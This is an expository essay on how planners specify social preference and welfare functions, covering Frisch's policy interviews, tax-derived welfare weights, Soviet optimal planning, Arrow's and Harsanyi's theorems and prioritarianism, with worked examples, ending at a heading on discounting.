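Question 1 pairs the good value of each variable with the bad value of the other. After that, only one number changes, here growth in the right package. The interviewer can skip question 2, because the left package now has fewer unemployed and the same growth. Each later value lies halfway between the last one and the most recent one that got the opposite answer, so the interval halves every time. Ten halvings would shrink an interval of four percentage points to 0.004 points, but the interviewer stops long before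 that because people can't judge such small differences. Frisch noticed that people take longer to answer as they get closer to indifference, and suggested that an interviewer could time them with a stopwatch to guess where the point of indifference lies.

In this run, an extra 13,000 unemployed is exactly as bad as 1.5 points of growth is good. To turn this into a weight, the economist has to assume a form for the function. The simplest is P = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂, where x₁ is unemployment in thousands, x₂ is growth in per cent, and p₁ and p₂ are constant weights. Indifference means that

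10p₁ + 2p₂ = 23p₁ + 3.5p₂,

so p₁/p₂ = −1.5/13, or about −0.115. An extra thousand unemployed costs as much as 0.115 points of growth.

Five variables form ten pairs, but the interviewer needs to ask about only four, as long as those four connect all five variables. If he knows how unemployment trades against growth and how growth trades against inflation, he can work out how unemployment trades against inflation. There are 125 such sets of four pairs (N^(N−2) sets of N−1 pairs for N variables), and he can ask about further pairs as a check.

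The interviews depend on what Frisch called the Santa Claus condition, which requires the politician to treat the packages as gifts and ignore the policies that might produce them. Suppose a finance minister believes that low unemployment always leads to inflation. If she is offered low unemployment together with stable prices, she may reject the package because she doesn't think it can happen. The economist would then mistake her belief about the economy for a preference. His model already includes the effect of unemployment on prices, so he would count it twice in the final plan.

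Frisch also used the condition to answer another of Allais's objections, that politicians can't set the values because they don't know econometrics. In his contribution to the study week, Frisch separated a "gross" form of the preference function, which the politician supplies in the Santa Claus spirit, from a "net" form. The politician needs no econometrics to supply the gross form, because working out what is possible is the analyst's job.

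This division of labour is sensible, but the condition is hard for politicians to meet because much of their work is judging what is feasible. It also excludes any concern about means. A government can reduce unemployment by hiring nurses or by conscripting young men into the army, and the package is the same in both cases. Someone who objects to conscription can't express this in her answers unless the interviewer includes conscription as another variable.

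### The interview of October 1970

In October 1970 Frisch tried the method on a senior civil servant in Norway's finance ministry. The official listed 17 matters he wanted to discuss, and they used the first five. The questions covered only the following year.

| Variable | Preferred bound | Deferred bound |
|---|---|---|
| Number of unemployed | 10,000 | 23,000 |
| Growth of gross national product (GNP) | 6% | 2% |
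| Regional inequality of income (a special index) | 0% | 40% |
| Rise in consumer prices | 2% | 7% |
| Balance of trade in goods | deficit of 3 billion kroner | deficit of 11 billion kroner |

In one very odd answer, the official seemed willing to give up a percentage point of GNP growth to improve the trade balance by only 123 million kroner, about 1.5 per cent of the distance between the two bounds for trade. At that rate, he would have given up 65 percentage points of growth to get from the deferred bound to the preferred one, which makes no sense in a country that grows by a few per cent a year.

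Frisch found the figure consistent with everything else the official had said. He had assumed constant weights, although he knew this was unrealistic for bounds so far apart. The indifference point happened to include a very large trade deficit, and Frisch said that a deficit of that size frightened the official. If so, 123 million kroner is the price of a point of growth only when the deficit is already alarming.

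A more flexible function can allow for this. For example, if the harm from a deficit grows with its square, cutting a deficit of 11 billion kroner by one krone is worth almost four times as much as cutting a deficit of 3 billion by the same amount. Frisch's explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the result. He could have tested it by repeating the questions from a small starting deficit, but he didn't mention doing so in the lecture.

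The choice of variable may also have contributed. Frisch thought that the trade balance ideally shouldn't be in the function, because people care about it only for its effects on other things, but he included it to keep the analysis simple. An official who fears a deficit is probably thinking of the devaluation or job losses that might follow. If the model also predicts those job losses, the plan counts them twice, as unemployment and as part of the trade balance.

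Frisch also checked whether the answers were consistent. A direct comparison of unemployment with regional inequality gave a ratio of 0.675 between their weights. The ratio was −0.1153 for unemployment against growth and −6.25 for growth against regional inequality, and the product of these two should equal the direct ratio. He gave the product as 0.723, although his quoted factors multiply to about 0.721. Either figure is about 7 per cent above the direct ratio, a result he considered fairly good for so few questions.

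The check is some evidence that the official wasn't answering at random, since random answers would seldom agree so closely. We can't infer from it whether he would have given the same answers a month later, or whether his colleagues would have agreed with him. Frisch accepted that people don't always do what they say in interviews. The official was also a civil servant, who advised the people who made the decisions, so even a perfect interview with him would not have produced the Norwegian government's preference function.

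### What became of the method

Frisch also talked to people with more power. His lecture mentions conversations with Jawaharlal Nehru of India and Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt. According to *How can the preferences of policy makers be operationalised in optimum control* (Blueschke, Weyerstrass and Neck, 2024), he interviewed Trygve Bratteli, a leading Norwegian politician who later became prime minister, and used the results with one of his models of the Norwegian economy.

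Norway doesn't seem to have ever set policy this way. Bjerve (1995), in *The influence of Ragnar Frisch on Macroeconomic Planning and Policy in Norway*, reports that the work on preference functions "remained academic" and that planners didn't use the interviewing techniques. The work hardly influenced them, except by clarifying what they meant by "goals" and "targets". Another problem was that Frisch often guessed the data his models needed. From the 1961 budget onwards, the government used a model called MODIS instead. Its users supplied figures for exports, investment and government consumption, and it calculated most of national output, imports and private consumption. Politicians then compared the results and chose among them without a preference function.

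Petter Jakob Bjerve, a former student of Frisch who ran the statistical office that built MODIS, called the attempts to construct preference functions "far too ambitious" and thought that Frisch had too simple an idea of party politics. Bjerve was not a neutral observer, because his office had disagreed with Frisch about how reliable data should be. But he gave Frisch great credit for Norway's national accounts and for training a generation of its economists, which makes his criticism more believable.

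Parties might resist publishing their weights. A party that states how much inflation it would accept for a thousand jobs gives its opponents something to quote at the next election. Coalition partners can also agree on a budget for different reasons, and negotiating common weights would reopen the disagreements that the budget let them avoid.

Leif Johansen, who worked with Frisch for many years, was one of the few economists to take up the idea, in *Establishing preference functions for macroeconomic decision models* (1974). He thought Frisch had turned to preference functions partly because Frisch, believing that economists had solved the problem of avoiding depressions, was aiming for something higher. Johansen's own model of economic growth had more practical success, and the Norwegian government used it for long-term projections from 1968.

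The Dutch economists Merkies and Nijman tried what Johansen called "direct interviewing" on the parties in their parliament. *The Measurement of Quadratic Preference Functions with Small Samples* (1981) describes how parliamentary groups rated 16 policy programmes, each of which set targets for five variables. A quadratic function allows a variable's weight to change with its level, as the Norwegian official's fear of deficits seems to require. But with five variables it has 21 unknowns (20 coefficients and a constant), which 16 ratings can't determine, so researchers have to add assumptions of their own.

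A more recent attempt in Slovenia used a much simpler questionnaire. In 2017 researchers sent it to six budget officials and the eight groups in the National Assembly, and eight of the 14 replied. The respondents awarded points to eight indicators, with 10 for the most important. Blueschke and colleagues then built an objective function that penalizes squared deviations from an "ideal" path for each indicator, and calculated the best fiscal policy up to 2030 with several sets of weights. One set used the average points directly. Another used only the ranking, so GDP growth, which ranked first, got a weight of 9 and inflation, which ranked last, got a weight of 2.

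The numbers 9 and 2 are arbitrary, like any numbers attached to a bare ranking. The points are nearly as arbitrary. A politician who calls growth more important than inflation hasn't said how much inflation she would accept for another point of growth, and she may put inflation last only because prices are currently stable. Frisch's packages avoid this problem because they specify definite amounts.

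In the Slovenian model, all the sets of weights led to broadly similar policies, which differed mainly in how actively the government used taxes and spending. This suggests that rough weights may be enough, but the researchers chose the ideal paths themselves and kept them fixed. The result may also not carry over to other countries, since earlier work on Austria had found that results depended more on the weights than on the planning horizon or the discount factor.

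Tinbergen always thought such a function would be too difficult to specify, according to *How econometric models help policy makers*, published by the CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau. Dutch policy makers and modellers work by trial and error, which resembles the last stage of Frisch's plan without the preference function. A minister can reject one forecast and ask for another without saying how much inflation she would accept for an extra job, so she never has to notice if that amount changes from one year to the next.

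### Reading weights off a tax system

A government's decisions may reveal weights that its ministers would never state in an interview. Economists have applied this idea to taxes with the inverse-optimum method. A welfare weight is the value placed on an extra euro for a person at a given income, relative to an extra euro of public revenue. An ordinary optimal-tax calculation starts from these weights and finds the best tax system. The inverse calculation assumes that the existing tax system is the best one and finds the weights that would make it so.

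Suppose a country taxes income above €100,000 at 50 per cent, and the people who pay this rate earn €200,000 on average. The government considers raising the rate to 51 per cent. If nobody changed their behaviour, the average top earner would pay €1,000 more.

But she would keep 49 cents of each extra euro instead of 50, which is 2 per cent less. She might therefore work less or find ways to report less income. Economists measure this response by an elasticity, the percentage by which her income falls when the share she keeps falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.25, her income falls by 0.5 per cent, or €1,000. The government loses about half of that in tax, so it gains only €500 from her overall.

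She is worse off by about €1,000. The income she gave up adds almost nothing to her loss, because after tax it was barely worth the effort of earning. If 50 per cent is the best rate by the government's standards, a small change in it should make things neither better nor worse by those standards. The government must therefore value her €1,000 loss the same as €500 of revenue, which gives her a welfare weight of 0.5.

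In general, for the top rate,

weight = 1 − [t/(1 − t)] × e × a,

where t is the tax rate, e is the elasticity, and a is the average income of those who pay the rate divided by the amount by which it exceeds the threshold. In the example, a is 200,000/100,000 = 2. Analysts use a similar formula further down the income scale.

| Elasticity | Revenue gained per €1,000 taken | Welfare weight of top earners |
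|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | €800 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | €500 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | €0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −€200 | −0.2 |

All four rows describe the same tax law, so an economist who is unsure of the elasticity is also unsure of the weights. A weight of zero means the government taxes top earners to the point where a higher rate would raise no more money. With a negative weight, a lower rate would leave the rich better off and raise more money, so either the government wants to make the rich worse off or it has made a mistake.

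*Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) applied the method to the tax plans in Dutch parties' election programmes. It found that every party gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor, and that the weights on the rich were close to zero.

Taken literally, the low weight of the poor means that even the parties of the left would rather give a euro to a middle-income household than to a poor one. Most people who think about redistribution would expect the weights to fall steadily as income rises, because an extra euro probably does more for someone who has little. That expectation fits the low weight of the rich but not that of the poor.

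But there are other explanations. Voters on middle incomes are numerous and can decide elections, so a party may favour them without thinking their needs are greater. A party may also believe that people should be rewarded for working, whatever their income, or it may overestimate how far benefits discourage work. Jacobs and his colleagues also found a strong bias towards the status quo. If parties propose only small changes to the tax system they inherit, their weights partly reflect earlier governments' compromises.

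As these explanations suggest, a tax system also reflects power and error, which is the main objection to the method. If a lobby of landowners blocks a land tax that most members of parliament want, the calculation gives landowners a high welfare weight. In the example above, suppose ministers wrongly think the elasticity is 0.5 and choose the 50 per cent rate to raise as much money as possible from the rich. An economist who knows that the elasticity is 0.25 will calculate a weight of 0.5, although the ministers gave the rich no weight. Economists can't tell from the tax law alone whether a weight reflects values, power or error.

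Even if the weights were accurate, a planner couldn't use them to improve the tax system they were inferred from, because the same calculation would return that system as optimal. They are more useful for comparing areas of policy. If a government's income tax implies a weight of 0.5 for top earners while its housing subsidies imply a weight of 0.9, at least one of the two policies doesn't fit the government's goals, and it still has to decide which to change.

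### The Soviet search for a single criterion

Planners can also set the criterion themselves. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet economists argued about what it should be, because some of them wanted to treat planning the whole economy as one optimization problem.

The mathematics went back to Leonid Kantorovich, whom a plywood trust asked in the late 1930s to help divide its work among different machines. He developed what economists now call linear programming, a method for maximizing a weighted sum subject to limits on resources. He also showed that an optimal plan implies a number for each scarce resource, equal to how much the objective would rise if the planner had one more unit of it. Kantorovich called these numbers "objectively determined valuations", and Western economists call them shadow prices.

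Nikolai Fedorenko and his colleagues at the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow wanted to extend this approach to the whole country. They called their proposal the System for the Optimal Functioning of the Economy, or SOFE. Planners would compute an optimal national plan, and factories would use the prices that came with it to make many of their own decisions. But these prices depend on what the plan maximizes.

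Suppose an economy has 120 units of labour and 80 units of steel. A bicycle takes one unit of each, and a coat takes two units of labour and no steel.

| Criterion | Bicycles | Coats | Value of one more unit of steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many sets of one bicycle and one coat as possible | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Bicycles + coats | 80 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Bicycles + 3 × coats | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Under the first criterion, half the steel is left over, so more of it would be worthless. Under the second, an extra unit of steel lets the planner make one more bicycle but half a coat fewer, so it is worth 0.5. These valuations are objective only in the sense that they follow from the criterion and the available resources. If a coat counts three times as much as a bicycle, the best plan contains no bicycles. The switch from 80 bicycles to none happens as soon as the weight of a coat passes 2, so a planner who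 is slightly wrong about the weights can end up with a completely different plan.

Kantorovich favoured a criterion like the one in the first row, with goods in fixed proportions. Viktor Novozhilov, another pioneer of mathematical planning, wanted to minimize the total labour needed to produce a given list of goods. Neither approach has to compare the value of a coat with that of a bicycle, because somebody has already fixed the proportions or written the list. Some economists around SOFE therefore wanted an objective function that valued people's consumption directly and could compare one mix of goods with another.

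This brought them into conflict with orthodox Marxist economists, who regarded utility as a bourgeois idea and thought that value came from labour. Other critics doubted that any single criterion could cover all the aims of a socialist society. Supporters replied that planners need a single criterion to compare plans and to give factories consistent prices.

The supporters were right that the prices have to be consistent, but planners can find them without first agreeing on a criterion. In a linear model like the one above, any plan that wastes nothing is optimal for some set of weights. For example, the plan with 40 bicycles and 40 coats is one of the best available if a coat counts exactly twice as much as a bicycle. Planners who reach this plan by bargaining can calculate its prices afterwards, as an economist calculates welfare weights from a tax system.

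The Soviet leadership never adopted SOFE as a whole, although planners used optimization for narrower problems such as freight transport. The State Planning Committee still drew up national plans by matching supplies to needs and negotiating with the ministries. Those plans often wasted resources. If a plan could have produced more of everything from the same resources, no set of positive weights would make it optimal.

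## Combining the interests of different people

To rank policies by how people fare, a planner needs a rule for combining their gains and losses. Even if she knows exactly how much unemployment a government would accept for faster growth, she may not know whose unemployment matters most.

Suppose farmers, anglers and commuters live in a river valley in equal numbers. The government can build a dam, allow mixed use or turn the valley into a park. The table shows each group's well-being under each plan. We assume for now that the scale means the same for everyone.

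| | Dam | Mixed use | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Anglers | 20 | 55 | 50 |
| Commuters | 60 | 50 | 85 |
| Sum | 180 | 155 | 175 |
| Product | 120,000 | 137,500 | 170,000 |
| Worst-off group | 20 | 50 | 40 |

A utilitarian planner adds up the groups' utilities and builds the dam. A planner who multiplies them opens the park, and one who considers only the worst-off group chooses mixed use.

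All three planners can reach uncomfortable decisions. The utilitarian would still build the dam if it left the anglers at 16. The planner who looks only at the worst-off group would keep choosing mixed use even if the park raised the commuters from 85 to 8,500. For the planner who multiplies, doubling one group's well-being exactly offsets halving another's, so a farmer at 100 has to gain 100 points to offset an angler's drop from 20 to 10.

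Majority voting uses only each group's ranking of the plans, not the numbers. Farmers and commuters prefer the dam to mixed use, farmers and anglers prefer mixed use to the park, and anglers and commuters prefer the park to the dam, so the majority's ranking is circular. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. If the valley's council votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the third plan always wins, so a chair who sets the agenda can get any result by choosing which plan to hold back.

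### Arrow's theorem

Other voting methods avoid the circle. The Borda count gives each plan three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, which in the valley produces a tie at six points each. Kenneth Arrow asked whether any aggregation rule at all could meet a few conditions that seem easy to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in their standard form:

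- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences society follows whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

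Arrow proved that no aggregation rule meets all five when there are more than two options.

The Borda count violates the independence condition. If the farmers move mixed use from second place to last, the park now wins by seven points to six, even though nobody has changed how they rank the park against the dam.

D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, starts a proof from the majority cycle. We can follow it in the valley by treating each group as one voter and leaving out ties.

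Independence means that society's ranking of two plans depends only on which voters prefer each one. Suppose the dam beats mixed use when only the farmers prefer it. Now let the farmers rank the plans dam, mixed use, park, while the other two groups rank them mixed use, park, dam. Society puts the dam above mixed use, and it puts mixed use above the park because everyone does. Its ranking must be transitive, so it also puts the dam above the park. Only the farmers prefer the dam to the park, so they also win alone on that pair. Similar steps cover every other pair, so a group that can win alone on one pair can win alone on all of them.

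When three voters disagree about a pair, one of them is always alone against the other two. The rule only has to settle whether the farmers win when they are alone, and likewise for the anglers and the commuters. That leaves eight possible rules:

- If nobody wins alone, the rule is majority voting, which cycles in the valley.
- If everybody wins alone, the minority always gets its way, and the valley's cycle runs backwards.
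- If exactly one group wins alone, it also wins whenever it has an ally, so it is a dictator. There are three such rules.
- If exactly two groups win alone, society goes against the third unless all three agree. There are three such rules, and each of them produces a cycle for some set of rankings.

The last kind of cycle can arise when society goes against the commuters whenever another group disagrees with them. Suppose the commuters rank the plans park, dam, mixed use, the farmers rank them dam, park, mixed use, and the anglers rank them park, mixed use, dam. Everyone prefers the park to mixed use, so society does too. But society also prefers mixed use to the dam, because the anglers disagree with the commuters on that pair, and the dam to the park, because the farmers do. Only the three dictatorships never produce a cycle.

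With six voters there are over two billion such rules, but one argument covers them all. It starts with a smallest group that can win against everyone else. If the group has two or more members, it can be split into two parts. Neither part can win alone, so the people outside each part can together outvote it. If one part has the farmers' original ranking, the other part the commuters', and everybody outside the group the anglers', the valley's cycle returns. If the smallest winning group is a single person who isn't a dictator, some group without her can also win, and D'Antoni shows that this leads to a cycle too.

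In an MIT lecture on utility, Richard de Neufville used a three-voter cycle to argue that "best" has no meaning in the design of complex systems with many stakeholders. He made an exception for cases where everything can go on one scale, such as money. Neither the cycle nor Arrow's theorem supports a conclusion this broad. The utilitarian planner's function has a clear maximum, the dam. The theorem only rules out a procedure that uses nothing but rankings and works for every combination of them.

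Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never cycles if the number of voters is odd and the options can be put in a line so that each voter likes them less the further they are, in either direction, from a favourite. The median voter's favourite then wins. The three plans can be ordered from most to least construction as dam, mixed use, park. The farmers' and anglers' preferences fit this order, but the commuters' don't, because they like both ends better than the middle. If the commuters came to prefer mixed use to the dam, mixed use would beat both other plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is some evidence that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to this pattern. But it doesn't help when the question is how to divide a sum of money and each group wants a larger share.

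### What comparisons of well-being add

The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework in 1970 so that a rule could use utility numbers as well as rankings. In this setting the utilitarian sum satisfies all five conditions. It works for any utility numbers, never produces a cycle, follows unanimous preferences, and has no dictator. It also satisfies independence, because the comparison of the dam with the park depends only on how people fare under those two plans. If the plan changes from the dam to the park, the farmers lose 60 points, the anglers gain 30 and the commuters gain 25, so the sum falls by 5.

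Sen found that numbers for the strength of each person's preferences are not enough by themselves. If the unit of each group's scale is arbitrary, a planner can double all the anglers' numbers. The sums then become 200, 210 and 225, and the park wins. To rule this out, somebody has to say how a point for an angler compares with a point for a farmer.

The rules require different interpersonal comparisons. The utilitarian has to compare gains and losses but not levels, since adding 100 to the anglers' well-being under every plan raises all three sums equally. The planner who looks at the worst-off has to compare levels, such as whether a farmer under mixed use is worse off than an angler under the dam, but she can ignore the size of the gap. The planner who multiplies needs a zero that means the same for everyone, because adding 100 to the anglers' numbers would give the dam the highest product.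 She doesn't need a common unit, since doubling the anglers' numbers doubles every product.

Arrow thought that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* connects with neoclassical economics. No experiment can compare a farmer's satisfaction with an angler's, but refusing to make such comparisons has odd consequences. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and the government considers moving some money from Peter to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against, as they would be if Peter were poor and Paul rich. A rule based only on who favours and who opposes the transfer has to treat the two cases alike, though hardly anyone thinks the two transfers are equally good.

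Adler bases his comparisons on what he calls extended preferences, an idea he takes from the economist John Harsanyi. An extended preference ranks lives rather than social states, which ordinary preferences rank. For example, someone might prefer living as a farmer in the valley with the park to living as an angler in the valley with the dam. Adler considers only the self-interested preferences that people would have if they were fully informed and rational, and he counts the farmer as better off only if everyone's extended preferences favor the farmer's life. This gives "better off" a definite meaning, but a commuter who has never fished may find it hard to compare the two lives, and the method leaves them unranked if people disagree.

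A simpler approach is to have each voter grade each plan as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and choose the plan with the highest median grade. With an odd number of voters, this meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left this possibility out. But the voters must mean the same thing by "good", so the method relies on a rough interpersonal comparison, expressed in everyday language. If voters may have very different standards, a similar impossibility result applies.

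### Harsanyi's argument for adding

If people's utilities can be compared, a planner can combine them in many ways, and the classical utilitarians said little about why the planner should add them up. Harsanyi offered a reason in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He started from Bergson's social welfare function and looked for principles that would narrow the choice of its form.

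His aggregation theorem concerns lotteries over social states, and it has three premises. Each person's ranking of the lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility, and so does society's. Society must also respect the Pareto principle for lotteries: if a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society, and it is better for society if it is also better for someone. It follows that society ranks social states by

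W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ is person i's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, aᵢ is her positive weight, and society ranks lotteries by the expected value of W.

To see why, suppose the valley's numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the government tosses a fair coin between the dam and the park. The expected utilities are 70 for the farmers, 35 for the anglers and 72.5 for the commuters. Since society maximizes expected utility, its utility for the toss must be halfway between its utilities for the dam and the park. Adding everyone's utilities meets this requirement, because 70 + 35 + 72.5 = 177.5, which is halfway between the two projects' totals of 180 and 175.

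Multiplying the groups' utilities fails the requirement that a coin toss between two plans be worth the average of their values. The two plans have products of 120,000 and 170,000, which average 145,000, but the toss gives the groups expected utilities of 70, 35 and 72.5, whose product is 177,625. A planner could value the toss at 145,000 by averaging the two products, but this can violate the Pareto principle. Suppose another plan gives the groups 69.5, 34.5 and 72 for certain. Its product is 172,638, so she prefers it to the toss, although every group's expected utility is half a point higher with the toss. Only a weighted sum avoids both problems in every case.

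The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If the anglers have twice the weight of the others, the park becomes the best option, as it did when their numbers doubled. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the society. If the groups' utilities are comparable and the observer has one chance in three of belonging to each group, the observer expects 60 from the dam, 51.7 from mixed use and 58.3 from the park, and so chooses the dam. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device but thought that people who didn't know their place in society would judge each option by the worst position they might occupy, which in the valley leads to mixed use.

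### Whether the utilities measure well-being

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities need not be a sum of well-being. These utilities rank social states in the same order as well-being, but the gaps between the utilities may partly reflect a dislike of gambling, as with the town's utility of 0.8 for its school.

Suppose the table measures well-being after all, and everyone in the valley is cautious. Each person would trade a fifty-fifty chance of 0 or 100 for a certain 25. Taking the square root of well-being fits this choice, since the square roots of 0 and 100 average 5, which is the square root of 25. If square roots also fit their other choices, they are these people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. With equal weights, the utilities sum to 22.2 for the dam, 21.6 for mixed use and 22.6 for the park. A planner who adds these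 utilities opens the park, while one who adds well-being builds the dam.

Harsanyi saw no point in distinguishing von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from well-being. He argued that a planner who always maximizes a sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities is acting as a utilitarian, and he called using another word for well-being a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen answered that welfare numbers could express a person's own view, reached by introspection, of how well off people are and how large the gaps between them are.

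Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds, calling the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before the 1940s "well-being" had no precise scale. People could say which of two lives was better, but the meaning of the word didn't settle whether one improvement was twice as large as another. If so, there was no independent quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with his utilities, and he was entitled to use lotteries to make the word precise.

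Greaves's reply is persuasive about exact ratios but less so about rough ones, since someone who says that a migraine is far more than twice as bad as a mild headache isn't thinking about gambles. Even if she is right, Harsanyi's theorem applies only to utilities that come from choices under risk. A government that measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are on a scale from 0 to 10 can't use the theorem to justify adding up the answers.

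### Unanimity for opposite reasons

Harsanyi assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in his lotteries, but people who argue about a real dam usually disagree about its effects as well as about what they want.

Suppose a farmer and an angler are considering removing an old weir from a river. The meadows will then either dry out or flood, depending on what lies under the riverbed. The farmer wants dry meadows, the angler wants flooded ones where fish can breed, and each is 90 per cent sure of getting the outcome they want.

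| | Meadows dry out | Meadows flood | Weir stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's utility | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Angler's utility | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Farmer's probability if the weir goes | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Angler's probability if the weir goes | 0.1 | 0.9 | |

Each of them expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 from removing the weir and 6 from keeping it, so both want to remove it. But a planner who gives them equal weight gets a total of 10 from removing it, whichever way the meadows turn out, and 12 from keeping it. She will therefore keep the weir whatever probabilities she uses, against both their wishes.

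She could agree with them only by favouring both the interests and the beliefs of the same person, for example by giving the farmer's interests most of the weight and also believing what he says about the riverbed. If she favours the farmer's interests but the angler's beliefs, removal looks even worse. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that if people differ in both values and beliefs, a planner who maximizes expected utility and follows every unanimous strict preference must completely adopt either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under the stronger Pareto principle that Harsanyi used, there is no consistent way to plan.

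Most people who work on this problem would rather give up the Pareto principle than the planner's consistency. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives a more direct reason to give up the principle. Mongin calls agreement spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his example, an international organization is deciding whether to pay for a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a richer neighbour. Some of the poor country's citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life, and the rest want it because they expect it to leave that way of life intact. Mongin thinks the organization shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

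This seems right as a claim about what is good for people. The farmer and the angler can't both be right about the meadows, so one of them is likely to regret the decision. But it doesn't follow that the planner may overrule them. If the weir is theirs and affects nobody else, many people would say they have a right to remove it. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from the democratic principle that citizens' decisions are legitimate because the citizens made them.

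An obvious repair is to count unanimity only when people agree on both their values and their beliefs. Mongin shows that this avoids the impossibility, but he doubts that shared beliefs should always bind the planner. In one example, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and a planner asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even. Each has drawn a white ball and assumes that the other probably drew a black one, so both answer "odd". The planner can infer from these answers that both balls were white, which makes the total even. The two people would have worked this out too if they had told each other their answers. Planners therefore have good reason to let people share what they know before counting their agreement as evidence.

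*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) limits the Pareto principle in another way, to preferences that don't depend on exact probabilities. If the farmer thinks the chance of dry meadows could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, his expected utility from removing the weir lies between 5 and 9. Keeping it gives him 6, so he has no robust preference between the two, and the planner is free to keep it. However, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that when beliefs are imprecise, one variant of the Pareto principle conflicts with respecting people's tastes, even if everybody considers the same range of probabilities.

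### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians hold that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off the person who receives it. The social welfare function that Adler defends is

W(x) = g(u₁(x)) + g(u₂(x)) + … + g(uₙ(x)),

where uᵢ measures well-being and g is increasing and concave, so it rises more and more slowly. Two conditions lead to this form, together with a requirement that small changes in well-being never cause jumps in the ranking. The Pigou–Dalton condition says that moving some well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as the total stays the same and the gap between them shrinks. Separability says that people whom a choice doesn't affect should have no influence on it. The sum of square roots has this form too, so the planner who added cautious people's utilities was making the same choices as a prioritarian who measures well-being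 directly.

Adler favours a version named after Atkinson, whose inequality measure the UNDP uses. It sets g(u) = u^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ln u when γ = 1. A higher γ means more curvature. To compare plans across different values of γ, the next table converts each total into the level of well-being that would be just as good if every group had it.

| γ | Dam | Mixed use | Park | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
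| 0 (the sum) | 60.0 | 51.7 | 58.3 | Dam |
| 0.5 (square roots) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 56.8 | Park |
| 1 (the product) | 49.3 | 51.6 | 55.4 | Park |
| 3 | 32.3 | 51.5 | 50.8 | Mixed use |
| Without limit (the worst-off) | 20.0 | 50.0 | 40.0 | Mixed use |

The three rules the planners began with therefore belong to one family. As γ rises, the choice switches from the dam to the park at about 0.24, and from the park to mixed use at about 2.6. The value of mixed use hardly changes across the table because it treats the groups almost equally, whereas the dam loses two-thirds of its value.

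One way to choose γ is to ask how much more a small gain is worth to someone at 20 than to someone at 100. The ratio is 5^γ, which is about 2.2 when γ is 0.5, 5 when it is 1 and 125 when it is 3. Few people would accept a loss of 100 points among the best-off to bring one point to the worst-off, so a γ of 3 looks too high for most tastes. Choosing between 0.2 and 0.5 is harder, and in the valley that choice decides whether the government builds the dam. A planner can at least publish the range of γ for which her preferred plan ranks first. The park ranks first over a wide range, so she can recommend it without knowing γ exactly.

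Prioritarians also have to answer Harsanyi. The planner who preferred the fourth plan to a coin toss was a prioritarian with γ = 1, and everyone in the valley wanted the toss. She can't appeal to Mongin's point about conflicting beliefs, because they all agreed that the coin was fair. Adler accepts that a prioritarian will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference in this way, and he gives up the Pareto principle for lotteries while keeping it for outcomes. His position is reasonable in this case, because the toss would give the valley either the dam or the park, and both are worse than the fourth plan by the planner's standard. Nobody would live at the expected levels of 70, 35 and 72.5. Still, she has to tell every group that she is refusing it a better prospect for the sake of a fairer result, which is a real drawback for a theory that starts from people's well-being.

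Adler also thinks the numbers should measure how well whole lives go, so an angler who has one bad year in an otherwise comfortable life has a weaker claim than one who has been poor since childhood. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie and others object that people who are suffering severely should be helped now, however good the rest of their lives has been. A planner could answer this objection by applying the function to each year separately, but she would then treat one person's hard year followed by an easy one much like inequality between two people. For most of his book, Adler assumes that the same people exist under every policy, which is false when a policy affects who is born.

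## Weighing future people and populations of different sizes

Suppose a coastal city can build a sea wall now that will save houses from flooding a century from now. Most of the people who will benefit haven't been born yet, and few of those who pay for the wall will live long enough to benefit. Economists compare the costs and benefits using a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce the value of a dollar for each year of delay.

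### The Ramsey rule

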